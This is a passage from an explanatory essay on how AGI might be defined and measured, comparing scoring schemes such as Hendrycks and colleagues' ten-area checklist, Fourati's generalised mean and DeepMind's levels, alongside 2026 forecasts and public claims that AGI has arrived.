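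Three explanations are still possible. AI may have crossed a real threshold suddenly, at some point in 2025 or 2026. This would explain the burst of progress in mathematics, and the poor results elsewhere would be due to a planner that is still weak, as Ruthenis said a new one might be. AI may instead have crossed a real threshold gradually, as its ability to form and use new concepts became more reliable. Or there may never have been a threshold, and mathematics may need many skills that improved together.

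The second and third readings predict almost the same test scores, so scores may never show which is right. A sudden crossing is easier to test. If the models now have a general planner, they should soon become good at work that nobody trained them for, including work that takes judgment. If they don't, they should remain better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply, and improve at other work only as fast as developers find ways to train them. So far that gap has persisted, and judgment has improved in small steps. This favours the gradual readings, but a year of results on a few tasks is limited evidence.

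### How fast from here?

Forecasters who have seen the same events still disagree. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

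Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

Whether AI research speeds up suddenly depends largely on how closely it resembles mathematics. Parts of it do, since a computer can check whether a program runs faster. Choosing a research direction is different, because it can take months or years to find out whether the choice was good. If computers can check most of the work, AI research could follow the same pattern as the open problems, with years of little visible change and then a rush of progress. If progress depends mainly on choosing directions, people will remain the bottleneck for longer, and even very capable models will make research only a few times faster.

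## Where should the line for AGI be drawn?

Patel's forecast for 2030 was about AI that matches the best experts in every field, while Erdil's date of 2040 was for the automation of all work. People use "AGI" for both, and for much easier achievements, so they can agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

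### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

The year before, Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and 31 others. The paper takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides that adult's abilities into ten areas based on CHC theory, and gives each area 10 points. An AI that gets all 100 points counts as an AGI under this definition.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
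| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storing memories means learning something and keeping it, such as a person's name from yesterday's conversation. Neither model could do this. Retrieval includes not making things up, and both models scored zero on that part.

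Workarounds can hide gaps in a model's abilities. A model with no long-term memory can reread a whole conversation before each reply, so it seems to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for this, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task lasts days or weeks.

These scores are old by the standards of the field. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's scores to represent leading AI. The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed exam, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may give it different scores.

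Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Their choice has some odd results, such as giving one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and two for knowing history.

### How an average can create a threshold

This system takes an ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a model could score 90 with no ability to store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking at all ten scores as well as the total.

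Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean:

M_p = (average of x^p)^(1/p)

Here *x* is the score in each area, and *p* controls how much a low score reduces the overall score. When *p* is 1, the overall score is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and when *p* is a very large negative number, it is close to the lowest score.

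Suppose a system scores 90 in nine areas and 0 in a tenth, memory. The ordinary mean is 810 ÷ 10 = 81. The geometric mean is 0, because it is calculated by multiplying the scores together and one of them is 0. The table shows what happens if the memory score improves while the others stay the same.

| Memory score | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
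| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The system's overall score hardly changes under the ordinary mean. Under the geometric mean, it jumps from 0 to 57 with the first point of memory, then gains only 33 more from the next 89 points. Researchers could therefore report the same test results as a sudden arrival of general intelligence if they used the geometric mean, or as steady progress if they used the ordinary mean. The threshold comes from the formula, as it does when a test gives marks only for a perfect answer.

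Fourati prefers the stricter rules because mental abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to build on what they learn. Engineers also find that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Fourati averages M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this average, GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24.

These figures depend heavily on how Fourati treats a score of zero. The stricter means would otherwise be zero for both models, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using one hundredth instead would raise the geometric mean to 39 and the overall score from 24 to about 36. Nobody can measure a model's memory well enough to choose between these two replacements.

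As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scores 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to its 24 than to its ordinary mean. This is weak evidence, because the percentage depends on how hard the designers chose to make the puzzles.

How far strengths can make up for weaknesses also depends on the work. Hearing doesn't matter for a system that translates documents, but a system that answers the telephone is useless without it, so no single value of *p* suits both.

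### A cluster instead of a checklist

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks adding up abilities misses what holds them together. His model is the biological species, whose members continue to share many traits because of common ancestry and interbreeding. The species is real even though hybrids blur its edges. Reynolds proposes that general intelligence is similarly a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them working together under strain. For example, when stress weakens someone's working memory, they can direct their attention more carefully and rely on what they already know.

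If this is right, general intelligence could be a real category without a sharp boundary. There would be no exact moment when a machine becomes generally intelligent, but where to draw the line would not be merely a matter of convenience.

Reynolds would therefore test an AI more than once. An examiner could teach the AI something, end the session, and check days later whether it still knows the material without its notes. The examiner could also check whether the AI makes fewer mistakes given several attempts, and whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses persists when the test conditions change. For this last check, Reynolds correlates the ten scores before and after the change. The correlation reflects only the pattern, so it would still be perfect if every score fell by half.

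He also objects to equal weights, arguing that a slow system can still learn, but one that can't store anything new can't build on experience. Yet his illustrative weights give storage only 7 points, fewer than Hendrycks and colleagues do, while reasoning gets 14 and mathematics 13. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 64, although its memory is no better.

Reynolds bases his weights largely on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in people. That factor reflects only differences between people, so an ability that nearly everyone has, such as storing memories, can get little weight even if it is essential. Reynolds acknowledges that human correlations are a poor substitute for experiments that weaken one ability and measure the damage to the rest. Researchers could run such experiments on AI systems.

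### Levels instead of a single line

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed grading AI by degrees. They rate how well a system performs and, separately, whether it is narrow or general. They compare their scheme to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Performance on most tasks |
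|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". It described a higher level, "Competent AGI", as the closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

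The scheme still draws a line between narrow and general systems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several levels of generality, including one for systems that can work across most areas of human thought.

Morris and colleagues also say that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This makes AGI easier to test, but it leaves out what some defenders of the threshold view care about most. Deutsch thinks a general mind chooses its own problems, but a system could reach the highest level on every task people set it without ever choosing one itself. Ruthenis's planner is a mechanism, so even a perfect test of what a system can do could miss it too.

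Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the overall grade. It lists ten faculties, including some that Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat separately, such as attention, social understanding and metacognition (knowing what one knows). It proposes giving people and AI systems the same unpublished tests under the same conditions, and reporting what share of people each system beats on each faculty.

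Many of these tests don't exist yet. The largest gaps are in learning, attention, metacognition and social understanding. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to fill them.

### Work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets the threshold for AGI by its consequences, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition doesn't depend on how a system works, but they object that some kinds of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value, and that a capable system might go unused for legal or social reasons. They would therefore ask whether a system could do the work, not whether it has replaced anyone.

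Contracts need a definition of AGI that lawyers can check. According to a 2024 report that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft had considered counting a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A profit measure could also miss systems that are AGI. If ten companies sold equally good AGIs, competition might push the price so low that none of them made much profit.

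### Which people would pass?

A definition of AGI based on human ability should give sensible results when applied to humans. Burnell and colleagues compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and one of their standards is scoring above the median on all ten faculties. Few people would meet that standard, even though it sounds like a description of an ordinary person.

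If the faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. The real share must be higher because of the positive manifold. If scores follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, roughly typical for human tests, the share above the median on *n* faculties is 1/(n + 1).

| Number of faculties | Unrelated | Correlated at 0.5 | Perfectly correlated |
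|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

About one adult in 11 would pass. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, a level that roughly one person in 100,000 would reach on the same assumptions.

The standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues is also harder to meet than it sounds. They explain that 100 points represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, not just someone with a degree. Most adults would lose points for calculus alone. The many adults who score low in surveys of literacy and numeracy would lose a lot more, as would Luria's unschooled farmers, though the evidence suggests that most of them can reason.

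Disability is an even clearer case. A blind person gets none of the ten points for vision, so they could still score up to 90 by the ordinary mean but would score 0 by the geometric mean. Someone with severe amnesia can't store new memories, yet may hold a conversation and solve a puzzle well. It would be absurd to say that either person lacks general intelligence.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the definition is for. If it is meant to describe general intelligence, a definition that excludes most people is wrong, because people are the only agreed example. It may still be a reasonable specification for a machine. An employer who wants one system to do many kinds of office work needs it to read charts and remember last week's instructions, even if some intelligent people can't.

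The same distinction helps researchers choose whether to compare a machine with a median adult, an educated adult or an expert. To find out whether it has the kind of mind that people share, they should test what nearly all adults can do without much schooling. *Humanity's First Exam* is closer to this than a test of calculus is. To predict whether it can do a job, they should compare it with people who do that job. To judge whether it can make discoveries or help build a weapon, they need to compare it with experts.

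Writers often treat these standards as the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly median human ability on most mental tasks, and equates this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. But Morris and colleagues compare AI only with people who have the relevant skill. The median person can't translate Japanese, so matching that person is trivial, but to count as Competent at it an AI must translate as well as the median Japanese speaker. Nobody has most human skills, so no human would qualify as a Competent AGI.

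Other writers use a separate name for each standard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak AGI, which performs at an average human level, from partial AGI, which does most tasks as well as an expert. Full AGI would do roughly all intellectual work at least as well as an expert, without supervision. Someone who says AGI is here and someone who says it is years away may both be right if they mean different kinds of AGI.

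Another weakness of a standard based on the average adult is that the average can change. Reading and number skills have fallen in several countries over the past decade. If the standard were the median adult in one of those countries, a model could come to qualify as AGI without improving.

### Has AGI arrived?

Huang's announcement in September was his second of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents the first time. Nvidia sells the chips that run these systems, so Huang is not a neutral judge. He may still be right, but nobody can check his claim without a definition of AGI.

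The research firm Forrester also thinks AGI has arrived, and it does give criteria. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It says GPT-6 Astra now meets the requirements for the first of four stages. The main evidence is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for earlier leading models, and wrote its own software tools as it played. When OpenAI added software that improved Astra's memory, the score rose to 99.9 per cent.

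These results are impressive, but Forrester's first stage of AGI is a low bar. A system qualifies if it works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call narrow AI. Forrester calls this AGI "just barely competent" and concedes that Astra loses what it learns at the end of each run and collaborates poorly.

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent also raises the question of whether to test a model alone or the complete system. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, with all its built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. They admit this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

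Among those who deny that AGI is here, Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that models are still worse than human experts at some especially important things, such as original research and leading a company. The theorems of 2026 are strong evidence against his claim about research, at least in mathematics, but METR's finding that models still can't design a useful test of AI supports it in another field. Marcus has named ten requirements in a bet about AGI. Forrester complains that several of them describe superintelligence, and that the line therefore moves further away as AI approaches it.

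More evidence about AI may not end the argument. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition:

| What the definition measures | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of depth and breadth | No |
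| A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| How efficiently a system learns new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Not enough evidence |

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 might now change the answer for learning new skills, which those games are meant to measure. The definitions would still conflict, though, because they measure different things.

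Aguilera Briones points out that the definition of AGI also matters because declaring that AGI has arrived can raise a company's value, trigger a contract clause or bring new regulation into force. Aguilera Briones therefore wants governments to ask who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. By this standard, a chip maker's announcement and an AI developer's own grading scheme both need an outside check.

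### Milestones for particular purposes

Governments and companies could avoid much of the difficulty of drawing a line for AGI by naming the ability they are worried about. Hendrycks and colleagues list several milestones that may come before or after AGI. Pandemic AI could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Cyberwarfare AI could plan and carry out attacks on power grids or banks. Recursive AI could, without human help, do all the research needed to build better AI. Replacement AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people.

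Recursive AI matters more than AGI for predicting sudden gains. A system might be able to design its own successor but unable to follow a tune or count the mugs in a picture. A definition that requires all ten abilities would not count that system as AGI, so a regulator who waited for a full score would act too late.

An AI that meets a broad definition is also unlikely to resemble an average person. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models are already far ahead of people in some areas while their weakest abilities are still below human level. AGI will arrive when the last of these abilities reaches human level, but the others may have changed the world by then.
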